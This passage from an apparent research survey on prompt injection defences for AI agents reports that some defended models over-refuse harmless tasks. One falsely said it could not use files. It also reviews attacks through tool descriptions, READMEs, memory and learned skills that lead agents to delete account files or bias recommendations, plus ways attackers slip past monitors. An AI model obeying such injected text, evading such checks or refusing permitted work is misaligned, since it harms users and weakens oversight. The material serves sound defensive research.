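Defences built specifically against injection have this problem too. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested StruQ, which separates instructions from data with special delimiters, and SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign. When a prompt contained two harmless questions from a general-knowledge test, the undefended Llama model refused the second question 4% of the time, while the StruQ version refused it 90% of the time. The StruQ version refused the first question only 6% of the time. Attacks in the training data tend to come after the real task, so the model had learned to refuse whatever came later, which is where tool results appear in an agent's prompt.

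Li and colleagues also report that words common in attacks raise false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, but that figure comes from separate filter models, not the defended models. A filter from ProtectAI flagged 53.9% of harmless prompts containing such words and 23.8% of the same prompts without them. Removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's rate only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else about the prompts must have caused most of its errors. The defended models' refusal rates on these prompts were at most about 12 points higher than those of their undefended versions, and one model's rate was slightly lower.

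In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) ran StruQ and SecAlign versions of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. These versions failed at the first step in 47–77% of harmless agent tasks, compared with 3% for undefended models. The SecAlign models often refused to act. When asked to find a report in a folder, one replied that it could not work with files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. The StruQ models mostly produced malformed tool calls.

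Some agents never recovered from failing at the first step. The SecAlign version of Mistral completed 1% of tasks, compared with 50.5% for the original. But the StruQ version of Llama failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80% of them, only six points fewer than the undefended model, so it must often have succeeded on a retry. Meta-SecAlign, which has a separate role for untrusted text, failed at the first step in only 5.2% of tasks. The failures therefore seem to come from particular training methods rather than from source training in general.

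*The Autonomy Tax* also reports that a defended model carried out requests like the account deletion 78% of the time. Li and Zhao included 160 of the test set's 289 attacks because undefended models had refused them and defended models had complied. The test set can therefore show that training sometimes makes a model less safe, but not how often.

### Perceiving the source and obeying the ranking

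Even a model that knows who wrote each message can obey the wrong one. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tried to locate such failures by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong:

- **Identification:** the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that matters.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning mentions the right instructions but decides wrongly which one wins.
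- **Realisation:** the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the answer violates it.

They tested three models on conflicts between a system message and a later user message, with zero, four or eight ordinary exchanges in between. On tasks about rules such as word counts, Qwen3.6-35B mostly failed at resolution when nothing separated the messages. As the conversation grew longer, it more often overlooked the system's instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety tasks were mostly in realisation. In one such failure, a model's reasoning included the rule that the answer must not contain a secret code, but the model then described its instructions in pseudocode and included the code.

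Gemma-4-31B showed the same gap between recognising a conflict and acting on it. The system message told it to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. It still answered in English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked it directly whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it was almost always right.

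This suggests a remedy that needs no training. The model checks its draft answer against its instructions and rewrites the draft if necessary. This check reduced failures on the rule-following tasks by 81–99%. Another version used a monitor to warn the model about conflicts before it answered. When attackers could revise their messages, the monitor had detected the conflict in nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, so better detection would have stopped few of them.

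Kariyappa and Suh's categories do not fully separate role confusion from other errors. They count a model as failing at resolution both when it mistakes a stranger's text for the user's and when it knows the source but misapplies the ranking. Their main tests also used conflicts between system and user messages, not instructions hidden in tool results. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer.

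### The wrong target or a weak label

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao take the shortcuts as evidence that source training has the wrong goal. They believe that what the model reads doesn't include the sender's identity or the user's permissions. Models trained with StruQ and SecAlign learned different shortcuts, which Li and Zhao attribute to the data rather than to a flaw in either method.

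Wang and colleagues think the aim is right but the label marking the source is too weak. In Llama's format, only a few delimiter tokens separate the system message from the user's. Models rarely encounter these delimiters before the last stages of training, and by then they are already very good at detecting which tokens come first. Training will tend to make them rely on whichever signal is easier to use.

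Their solution was to mark every token. A transformer gives each token a position number, and Wang and colleagues left a gap in the numbering between the two messages. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets position:

*k* + 1 + *d*

instead of *k* + 1. The order within each message stays the same. With *d* = 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma, training on the original examples gave these results:

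| Attacks resisted | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system prompt | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Forcing "Access Granted" | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Training the delimiters' own representations made little difference. The gap did not help in every case, since Llama's resistance to another set of attacks fell from 90% to 85%. The provenance-aware transformer supports the weak-label view more strongly, because its labels helped mainly against new attacks. That result is hard to explain if models can learn only surface features.

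Li and Zhao object that a special role for untrusted text is useful only if someone has already identified the attacks. This seems mistaken, because a program can give that role to every tool result, harmless or not. They did this themselves with Meta-SecAlign, which completed 89.7% of AgentDojo's tasks. In a separate test on single prompts, however, putting the attack text in the untrusted role raised the share of attacks that Meta-SecAlign resisted from 68.0% to 79.6%, which only matched the undefended model.

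Li and Zhao's argument about authority is stronger. Kariyappa and Suh describe an email that asks when a company's next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of new mail, the email is only information. If the user wants the agent to answer new mail, the same email becomes part of the task, though the system message may forbid revealing the date. The email's source is the same in both cases, so recognising the source perfectly would not be enough for the agent to know what to do. Ana's invoice raises the same difficulty.

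Memorisation also comes in degrees. SecPO's resistance carried over from ordinary requests to agents, so its training must have taught something broader than a list of phrases, but that does not prove the model recognises sources. Ye and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by running role probes on defended models to check whether training has changed how they represent injected text or has only taught them more attack patterns.

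Whether a model learns to recognise the source or only the look of text also affects its users. If Ana's assistant cannot tell her request from a stranger's imitation, it can protect her files only by treating every request to upload them as suspicious. Ye and colleagues point out that the model's judgement of what is allowed then replaces the user's authority, which OpenAI's chain of command is meant to prevent.

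### Shortcuts in harm training

Training a model to judge harm can go wrong in the same way, as Wu and colleagues' work on consequence-blindness showed for risky-sounding wording. A model may learn an easier cue even if, as Li and Zhao argue, the harm in an answer is present in the text. In Kariyappa and Suh's experiments, when checking its own drafts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often accepted refusals that quoted the secret phrase it was supposed to protect.

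Ye and colleagues found a more serious weakness in six OpenAI models. They took 313 harmful requests and added text that imitated the model's own reasoning, a role that models are trained to trust. The models complied with at most 4% of the original requests, but with about 60% on average once the text was added. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. When the researchers rewrote the added text in an ordinary style but kept its argument, compliance fell to 10%.

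The answers would have been equally harmful in either style, so a model judging only harm would have refused both. Several of these models had learned to reason about written safety policies before answering. The GPT-5 models, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions, did better but still complied with 17% to 52% of the requests. Reasoning about consequences protects a model only if it can tell its own reasoning from someone else's, so this kind of harm training depends partly on recognising the source. A separate reviewer that never sees outside text, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, is less exposed to this attack.

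Shortcuts in judging harm and in judging sources can be addressed in a similar way, by training on examples where the easy cue and the right answer disagree. Wang and colleagues warn that developers who do this one cue at a time will keep discovering new ones. For actions, the text may also contain no better cue to learn. A payment call, for example, does not show who owns the account.

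## What happens when influence arrives through an unfamiliar channel

A model that recognizes attacks by their resemblance to training examples may fail when an instruction arrives by a route its developers did not prepare for. A new route may also mislead a model that judges where an instruction came from, but it should not affect one that judges what harm would follow. Researchers can test this by moving an instruction to a different location without changing its wording.

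### One instruction in 36 places

Guo and colleagues, a different team from the one behind IH-Challenge, ran this test in *Where You Inject Matters*. They built 30 long tasks in three settings: coding, office work in applications such as Slack and GitHub, and tool use based on AgentDojo. In a coding task, for example, the agent has to look over a project and then complete two to five separate programming jobs, so it reads many files. Across the three settings, an attacker could leave text in 36 places, including documentation, data files, chat messages, calendar entries and restaurant reviews.

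For each of 24 attacker goals, the team kept the wording fixed and changed only where it appeared. Ordinary code then checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction. The team counted only runs in which the agent had read the text, because an agent that never opens a file hasn't shown that it can resist the instruction inside.

The table shows the percentage of the time GPT-5.4 complied in the coding tasks, for six kinds of harm. The averages are simple means of the six columns. For comparison, the researchers also put the text at the end of the user's own message and in the description of the tool the agent uses to run commands.

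| Location of the instruction | List all files | Add insecure database code | Copy the account file | Write biased selection code | Add a destructive alias | Delete the account file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 66 | 89 |
| Tool description | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 94 |
| README | 86 | 79 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| TODO file | 61 | 59 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
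| Data file | 30 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Code file | 19 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The account file is the system's list of user accounts, and the alias would turn a common command into one that erases the machine.

Compliance depends heavily on the channel, averaging about 94% for the tool description, 30% for a README and 12% for data files. A model that judged only harm would have complied at similar rates in all six rows. The column for deleting the account file is the most worrying for supporters of consequence-based training. GPT-5.4 never deleted the account file when the instruction was in a project file, which looks like sound judgement about harm, but it did so 67% of the time when the instruction was in the tool description.

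Success also depended on the harm an instruction would do. An instruction in a README to list files succeeded 86% of the time, while one to delete the account file never did. A model that judged only the source would have treated the two alike.

Text in the user's own message carries the user's authority, so a source-based rule gives no reason to refuse it, and that row tests only the model's judgement of harm. GPT-5.4 always complied with four of the requests and refused the two destructive ones about a third of the time. Some of this compliance is reasonable, since users may list their own files and perhaps wreck a disposable test machine. Writing a function that selects scholarship applicants by minority status, which the model did every time, is harder to excuse.

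The tool-description row is harder to interpret. Developers normally write the description of an agent's own command tool, so the model had some reason to treat it as authoritative. If an attacker changed it, the model may have ranked its sources correctly but been wrong about who wrote the text.

Role tags cannot explain the differences among the four kinds of file. All four reach the agent as tool results with the same tag and rank, yet compliance averages 30% for a README and 7% for a code file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, meaning that an agent acts as if some parts of its environment deserve more trust than others. They observed the agent's behaviour and did not measure trust inside the model. One plausible cause is that programmers put instructions in READMEs, so a model learns to look for them there.

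The table covers only one wording of the attack and ten coding tasks. With three positions in each file, each README figure probably rests on about 30 runs, and zero successes in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Nobody rated the harms for severity, either. Adding a database function also looks like ordinary programming while deleting the list of accounts does not, so the drop from 86% to zero could partly reflect how well the request fits the work. The results for the biased function may be weak evidence of this. That request succeeded in 10% of cases in code files and never in a README, the reverse of the pattern for listing files, and a request to write a function fits better in a code file.

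In the other settings, compliance also varied widely with where the instruction appeared. In the office tasks, GPT-5.4 passed on a phishing notice 23% of the time when the instruction was in a GitHub comment, 17% in Slack, 9% on a wiki page and never in an issue ticket. In the tool-use tasks, the older GPT-4o obeyed instructions in web pages and reviews 55–64% of the time, depending on the group of attacks, but those in emails only 19–36% of the time.

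An agent usually reads its sources in the same order, so the researchers checked whether that order explained these results. They ran one office task in all 24 possible orders, 1,440 runs in total, and found little difference between text the agent read first and text it read last. Position within a document mattered more. GPT-4o obeyed 39.5% of instructions at the start of a document and 51.2% at the end. Moving a sentence to the bottom of the same page changes neither its source nor the harm it would cause, so GPT-4o must also have been responding to something other than source or harm.

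The most dangerous channels also varied by model. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to web pages, local files and reviews, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to shared documents and calendar entries. A developer therefore cannot protect every agent with one list of dangerous channels.

### The newest models in the same test

Newer models did much better. The table shows the share of instructions that agents followed after reading them, averaged over the places in each setting.

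| Model | Coding | Office work | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |

Developers have evidently made models far more resistant to this wording in many locations, which counts against the idea that each new location needs its own training. But these averages leave out tool descriptions and the user's message, and Guo and colleagues report results for those two locations only for GPT-5.4. We therefore can't tell from the near-zero results whether the newest models still have GPT-5.4's main weakness.

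They also depend on the fixed wording, which posed as a message from the user. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, in OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other tool content succeeded 2.9–3.8% of the time, depending on the version of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks, in which an automated attacker wrote as the user, succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 study of adaptive attacks is a general reason for caution, since defences that stop fixed wording often fail once attackers can revise it.

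GPT-5-mini never followed the attackers' instructions in the tool-use tasks, which come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that has been public since 2024. In the coding and office tasks, it followed about one in five. A developer who had tested it only on AgentDojo's channels would have thought it immune. The gap may not be due to the channels alone, because the attackers' goals and the software around the model also differed between settings.

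### Ignoring an instruction and rejecting it

When an injection fails, the agent may have openly rejected it or carried on with its work. Among the failed injections in Guo and colleagues' tool-use tasks, GPT-4o ignored the injected text in 81.3%, tried and failed to carry it out in 18.0%, and explicitly refused in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and refused in 33.2%.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found even fewer refusals among 19 models working at a command line, none of which refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs. The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable, because Guo and colleagues reported refusals as a share of the failed attacks that the agent had read, while Nguyen and colleagues reported them as a share of all attacked runs. In both studies, agents that resisted an attack usually did so silently.

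An agent's failure to respond to an injected instruction is weak evidence that it resisted, because there are several other possible causes. The simplest is that the agent never saw the text. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 20 tasks, each designed around three tool calls, and moved an injection from the first tool result to later ones. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in the first result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and never after that. The breakdown of the runs suggests that this decline did not happen because the agent grew more careful as it worked.

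| Tool result containing the text | Followed | Reached but not followed | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Most of the failures with later injections happened because the agent finished its task before it reached the injected text. When asked about the week's meetings, for example, it read the calendar and answered, so an injection in the contact list had no effect. Among runs that reached the text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 when the text was in the first result and 4 of 7 when it was in the second, which is hardly a difference with so few runs.

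Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection in the same tasks, but when the injection was in the first tool result, it called no tools in nine of the 20 runs. Those nine runs count towards its score even though it never encountered the injection in them. In the four deletion tasks, it declined the user's request, said it lacked permission or suggested doing the job by hand. In the other 11 runs, it called tools and did not follow the injection. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar warning about Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose attack success rate of 3.2% was the lowest in their study, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

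Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only text the agent had read. But the agent may have ignored that text because a stranger wrote it, which is what source training aims for. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to answer as if it had never seen a misaligned instruction, so a model that successfully resisted an instruction in this way would not mention it either. Or the agent may have ignored the text because it had little to do with the agent's next step. In that case, there is no reason to expect the agent to ignore it when an attacker moves it to the end of the page, or to a README that the agent is reading for instructions.

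An open rejection at least shows that the model recognized the text as an instruction and decided not to follow it, although it may have been reacting to familiar wording. Ana also learns that someone tried to misuse her assistant. If the agent silently ignores an instruction, testers could check whether it used judgement or overlooked the text by putting an instruction the user does want followed in the same place. If the agent ignored that one too, its silence would not be evidence that it had considered anyone's authority.

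### Results by channel in the companies' own tests

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and some give separate figures for each channel. VentureBeat reported such figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

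Later models improved in the weaker channels. In May, according to another VentureBeat report, attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

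These figures come from different attacks in different environments, so they do not isolate the effect of the channel the way Guo and colleagues did. An attacker may also find more to exploit in a graphical interface than in a narrow coding tool. Still, Opus 4.6's result of zero in coding would have been a poor guide to its safety in other environments.

OpenAI's cards have covered fewer channels. VentureBeat noted in May that the GPT-5.5 card covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The GPT-5.6 results were broader. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports robustness scores (1 is perfect) of 0.999 or 1.000 on connectors, but 0.897–0.946 on a test of search and function calling. The second test was designed to be harder, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the channel. But agents do most of their work through function calling, so the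 lower scores are probably more relevant to Ana.

### Tool descriptions

When developers wrote all of an agent's tools themselves, they could treat the tool descriptions in its prompt as part of their own instructions. Agents now often connect to other people's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, so strangers may have written the descriptions.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) examined 12 frameworks for building agents and found that the tool description was the only entry point they all exposed. Text placed there reaches the model before it starts on any user task, so Ana's assistant could read an attacker's instructions before she asked it for anything. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises an earlier test, MCPTox, which used 1,348 malicious cases built around 353 real tools. The 20 agent setups tested generally failed, and more capable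 models were often easier to exploit.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* gives the cleanest comparison with tool results, because it tested 13 models with identical text in both places. The table shows three of the most extreme results.

| Model | Attacks that succeed in tool results | Attacks that succeed in tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
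| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |

Attacks in tool descriptions were more dangerous than attacks in tool results for only some models. Across all 13 models, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time in tool results and 31.5% in tool descriptions. Moving the text from one to the other changed which model looked safer in 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models. For most models, testing only tool results would miss little. The higher of the two rates was only 1.4 percentage points above the tool-result rate for the median model, but the difference was 29.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 65.8 for Gemini 3 Flash.

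GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the tool results, but attacks in descriptions succeeded 18–41% of the time, depending on the type of task. We might expect this from a model that has learned to distrust tool results but still treats descriptions as the developer's words. The experiment did not test this explanation, which would not account for Gemini 3 Flash's result unless Google's training had a similar gap. Results varied even more with the attacker's goal than with the location of the text, so channel and harm both mattered here, as they did in the coding tasks.

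Some simple source-based defences did not carry over from tool results to tool descriptions. On a set of banking tasks with three models, repeating the user's request lowered the success rate of attacks in tool results from 18.1% to 10.4%, but the rate for attacks in tool descriptions rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%. Putting markers around tool results made little difference to either kind of attack. A filter that withheld tool specifications from the model stopped every attack of both kinds but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

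Developers can also correct the label. *Weighing the Envelope* describes TRUSTDESC, a proposal to treat a tool's supplied description as untrusted and generate a new one from the tool's code. This should remove instructions unrelated to what the tool does, though a developer still has to decide whether to trust the code. An action gate whose reviewer never reads tool descriptions would not need this change.

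### Memory and learned skills

Memory makes an unfamiliar channel harder to recognise, because the agent may have written the stored text itself. Some agents also turn records of their past work into skills, which are reusable procedures for later tasks. A stranger's instruction that passes from those records into a skill may look like the agent's own knowledge.

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against attackers who plant a harmful record in the history from which an agent learns. Deleting the record often came too late, because the agent had already learned skills from it. The attack counted as triggered when the agent selected a skill that automated checks judged to violate a policy, whether or not this caused real damage. In 25 matched tasks, the attack triggered 17 times when the record itself was in the agent's context and ten times when the agent used skills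 learned from such records. After the researchers deleted the records, the skills still triggered it eight times.

Reviewing the text for harm also worked much worse after the agent had rewritten it. A language model flagged 98.5% of the planted records but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX made from them. In a separate sample, it flagged 36.7% of the skills when it saw only their content and 10.0% when it also saw their harmless-sounding names and documentation. The reviewer was judging actions partly by how they were described instead of by their effects, much as models do when a user rewords a harmful request.

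Ying and colleagues then compared this review with a monitor that blocked actions matching a list of risky patterns. On 15 tasks with SkillX, the attack triggered once with the review alone, never with the monitor alone, and twice with both. The review had removed some skills from the library, so the agent chose others whose actions matched none of the monitor's patterns. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that adding a second defence does not always improve protection.

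The monitor depended on wording too. In a second system, Anything2Skill, the attack still triggered in 85% of 20 tasks with the original 16 patterns, because the skills described the same actions in different words. After seeing these failures, the team added 38 patterns, which reduced the rate to 20%, or 5% when combined with the review. All the experiments used a single model, and the team did not measure how often the SkillX monitor would block harmless work.

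A source label should be less sensitive to rewriting. Ying and colleagues recommend linking each skill to the records it came from, so that deleting or quarantining a record prompts a review of everything derived from it. They did not test this recommendation, which applies the information-flow rule to skills.

Using those labels to block skills would give Ana the same approval burden as Maloyan and Namiot's gate, because an agent's records of its work usually include outside text, so nearly every skill would count as untrusted. Using the labels only to find and remove contaminated skills is more practical, but someone first has to discover that a record was malicious.

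### An experiment with matched models

No published study seems to have trained matched models, one on source and one on harm, and then tested both on a channel and a harm absent from training. IH-Challenge's gains carried over to injections in tool results, but the study had no harm-trained model for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues come somewhat closer, testing five models against a set of especially successful attacks. Marking each piece of text with its source reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 25.7%, while two classifiers designed to recognise harmful chat left it at about 44%.

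That comparison favours source information, but it is unfair to the consequence-based view because the classifiers judged text designed to look harmless and were not used to predict the effects of the agent's next action. Neither method involved training the agent. An explicit instruction to resist injections did better than both, lowering the rate to 14.3%.

A direct test would train three copies of one base model on the same tasks with equal computing power. The source copy would learn to follow instructions from people with authority and disregard all others, including harmless ones. The harm copy would learn to decline damaging actions and carry out harmless ones, whoever asked. The control copy would learn the tasks without any attacks.

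The training examples would need to include every combination of trusted or untrusted source and harmful or harmless act. If strangers made all the harmful requests, the copy trained to judge harm could score well by learning to distrust strangers, and the copy trained to judge source could score well by learning to recognise harm. The source copy would also have to be trained to obey some harmful requests from users, so the researchers should simulate the harms in a sandbox.

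They would leave some channels, such as memory and tool descriptions, out of the training entirely, along with some harms, such as changing the details of an account. The test would then cover familiar and new channels, each with familiar and new harms. Let *p*₀(*c*, *h*) be the attack success rate against the control copy when an instruction to do harm *h* arrives through channel *c*, and *p*ₘ(*c*, *h*) the rate against trained copy *m*. The protection that training provides is:

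G*ₘ*(*c*, *h*) = *p*₀(*c*, *h*) − *p*ₘ(*c*, *h*)

Suppose attacks on the control copy succeed 60% of the time through email, a familiar channel, and 80% through memory, a new one. If the rates are 5% and 50% for the source copy, its protection, measured as the gap from the control, falls from 55 points to 30. If they are 20% and 35% for the harm copy, its protection rises from 40 points to 45. Without the control, harm training would seem to have weakened in the new channel, when attacks through memory were simply more effective against every copy. The same calculation for a new type of harm would show whether source training holds up better than harm training there, as its supporters expect.

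Several details of the test could decide its result. Only runs in which the agent reads the text should count, and attackers should get the same number of attempts against each copy. People should rate how severe the harms are beforehand. The test should include instructions that users want followed, such as a payment reminder in a calendar, so that a copy cannot score well by rejecting everything from a new channel. The agent also needs a way to look up relevant facts, such as who owns an account, because otherwise the copy trained to judge harm could not recognise a theft.

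The researchers would also have to decide how the program labels the new channel. If it correctly tags a stored note as outside text, the test shows whether the source-trained copy applies a familiar tag in an unfamiliar place. If it wrongly tags the note as the developer's, even a perfect source-trained copy would obey the note, while a harm-trained copy could still refuse. GPT-5.4's willingness to delete the account file on the basis of a tool description suggests that harm judgement may weaken in this situation. But OpenAI trains its models to consider both source and harm, so the description's apparent authority may have overridden GPT-5.4's judgement of the damage. Testing a copy trained on harm alone would show whether the weakness comes from combining the two.

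## Hijacks that look harmless, and harms that nobody injected

Testing a defence by moving an instruction between channels requires an instruction to move and a harm to measure. Some hijacks do too little visible damage to trigger a consequence-based defence, and some harm happens without any outside instruction for a source-based defence to trace.

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to find a cheaper electricity supplier. A comparison site might contain a hidden instruction to rank one company first, and Ana would receive an ordinary-looking recommendation. Another site might list a false price without containing any instruction. Even without an attacker, the assistant might download years of her bank records to estimate her usage when one bill would have been enough.

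### Wrong answers that look right

A typical test injection tells the agent to do something unrelated to the user's task, such as changing a password while it schedules a payment. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses injections that keep most of the correct result and change one part. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment, starting on 1 April, that matches their usual Spotify payment of 50. One injection moves the date to 2 April, and another raises the amount to 51. The study classifies the new date as incorrect but not harmful and the new amount as harmful, using criteria informed by OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies.

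Every model faced the same instructions, with three attempts per case. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one attempt worked. The document tasks include answering questions, summarising and completing code.

| Model | Documents: unrelated | Documents: incorrect | Documents: harmful | AgentDojo: unrelated | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
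| Meta-SecAlign | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 21.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 32.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 10.9 | 4.1 |

All seven models in the study followed the incorrect instructions more often than the harmful ones, as we would expect if safety training had taught them to watch for harm. On the document tasks, Claude Opus 5 followed the incorrect ones nearly five times as often. But harm may not fully explain the gap, because the incorrect answers also resembled the correct ones more closely than the harmful answers did, judging by how likely a model was to produce them.

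The results are no better for source training. A model that judged only the source would have resisted a payment of 51 as firmly as a new password, yet Meta-SecAlign failed more than ten times as often on the incorrect answers as on the unrelated ones. SecPO did much better against a similar attack, the injected wrong diagnosis, so better training can narrow the gap. The model that wrote Gong and colleagues' attacks also had help that a stranger would lack, since it saw the user's request and a correct answer.

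Labels outside the model would not easily solve the Spotify case. The correct amount comes from the user's transaction records, and the injection is in the subject line of one of those transactions. Both carry the same label, so a policy strict enough to block the injected payment of 51 would also block the correct payment of 50. A reviewer could catch the error by looking up the earlier payments, but it would be redoing the task instead of judging how harmful the payment is.

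### Planted preferences and delayed effects

Companies already try to bias assistants' recommendations. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opens a link that sends the assistant a prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Because the link supplies the prompt, the instruction may reach the assistant under the user's role tag, and a source-based defence that relied on the tag would accept it.

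A consequence-based defence can miss biased recommendations because each one may do very little damage. Suppose a planted preference costs each user 20 euros a year, and the defence blocks only recommendations with an expected loss above 50 euros. Every recommendation passes, even if 100,000 users lose a total of two million euros a year. A lower threshold would not help much, since a reviewer can't tell that a recommendation is biased unless it compares the alternatives itself.

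Memory can also delay an attack's effect. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes how outside content got assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to store false memories about their users, which could then influence the assistants' tool use in later sessions. Prompt-based defences worked inconsistently across models and against adaptive attacks. A classifier using the models' internal activations did better, separating injected examples from the rest with an AUROC of 0.93–0.99.

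*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tests the delay directly with four separate sessions. The agent saves a malicious instruction in the first, does harmless work in the next two, and has a chance to act on the instruction in the fourth, after the program has discarded the original conversation. During a harm check in the first session, the instruction looks like a compliance rule. By the fourth, it looks like something the agent already knew. A source label kept with the memory, as in Maloyan and Namiot's gate, could link the rule in the fourth session to its origin in the first.

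*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an attack in which only three planted memory records biased an agent's choice of tools, with success rates of up to 85.9%. It also cites a finding that ordinary defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

### Steps that are harmful only together

A check on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful agent tasks, such as tampering with audit records, and had a language model split each one into about six steps. Three guard models, which classify text as safe or harmful, labelled about 97% of the steps harmless when given them one at a time. Agents often refused the complete tasks but refused the separate steps much less often.

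In these tests the harmful request comes from the user, so its origin gives no more reason to stop than in other jailbreaks. A consequence-based defence could still work if it considered the steps together. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, receives all the tool calls so far. But Kothamasu and colleagues point out that someone could spread the steps over several accounts or models, so that no single reviewer would see them all.

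A check needs to assess the whole sequence of tool calls, because asking the agent to think harder about each one is not enough. In *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), prompting the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each call reduced the success of such attacks by up to 28.8%, but much of this protection disappeared when attackers adapted.

### False facts and misapplied true ones

Outside text can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) compares two websites that sell airline tickets for £100. One tells agents to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. The other falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days.

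A model trained to treat outside text as data should ignore the command on the first site. On the other site, treating the text as data causes the error. The agent accepts the refund as a fact, calculates that the ticket costs £10, and buys it because the user asked for the cheapest one. The source-based rule allows the purchase because the only text in I(*a*) is the user's request.

A harm check would probably allow it too, because buying a £100 ticket is normal for a travel agent. If the lie had led the agent to send money to a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, the action might have looked wrong. Here, the purchase looks wrong only once the refund is known to be false. Checking the user's permission does not help either, since the user authorised the agent to buy the cheapest ticket it could find.

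Schlichtkrull measured the problem by asking 19 models whether to include each of 60 invented documents, on subjects such as health, finance and charities, in a summary for a user. The models chose to include between 61.7% and 98.3% of them. They included documents about fake charities most often, at 99.5% on average. The table shows the results when the models also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical note about its publisher, or both.

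| Model | No help | Refutation | Note on the publisher | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |

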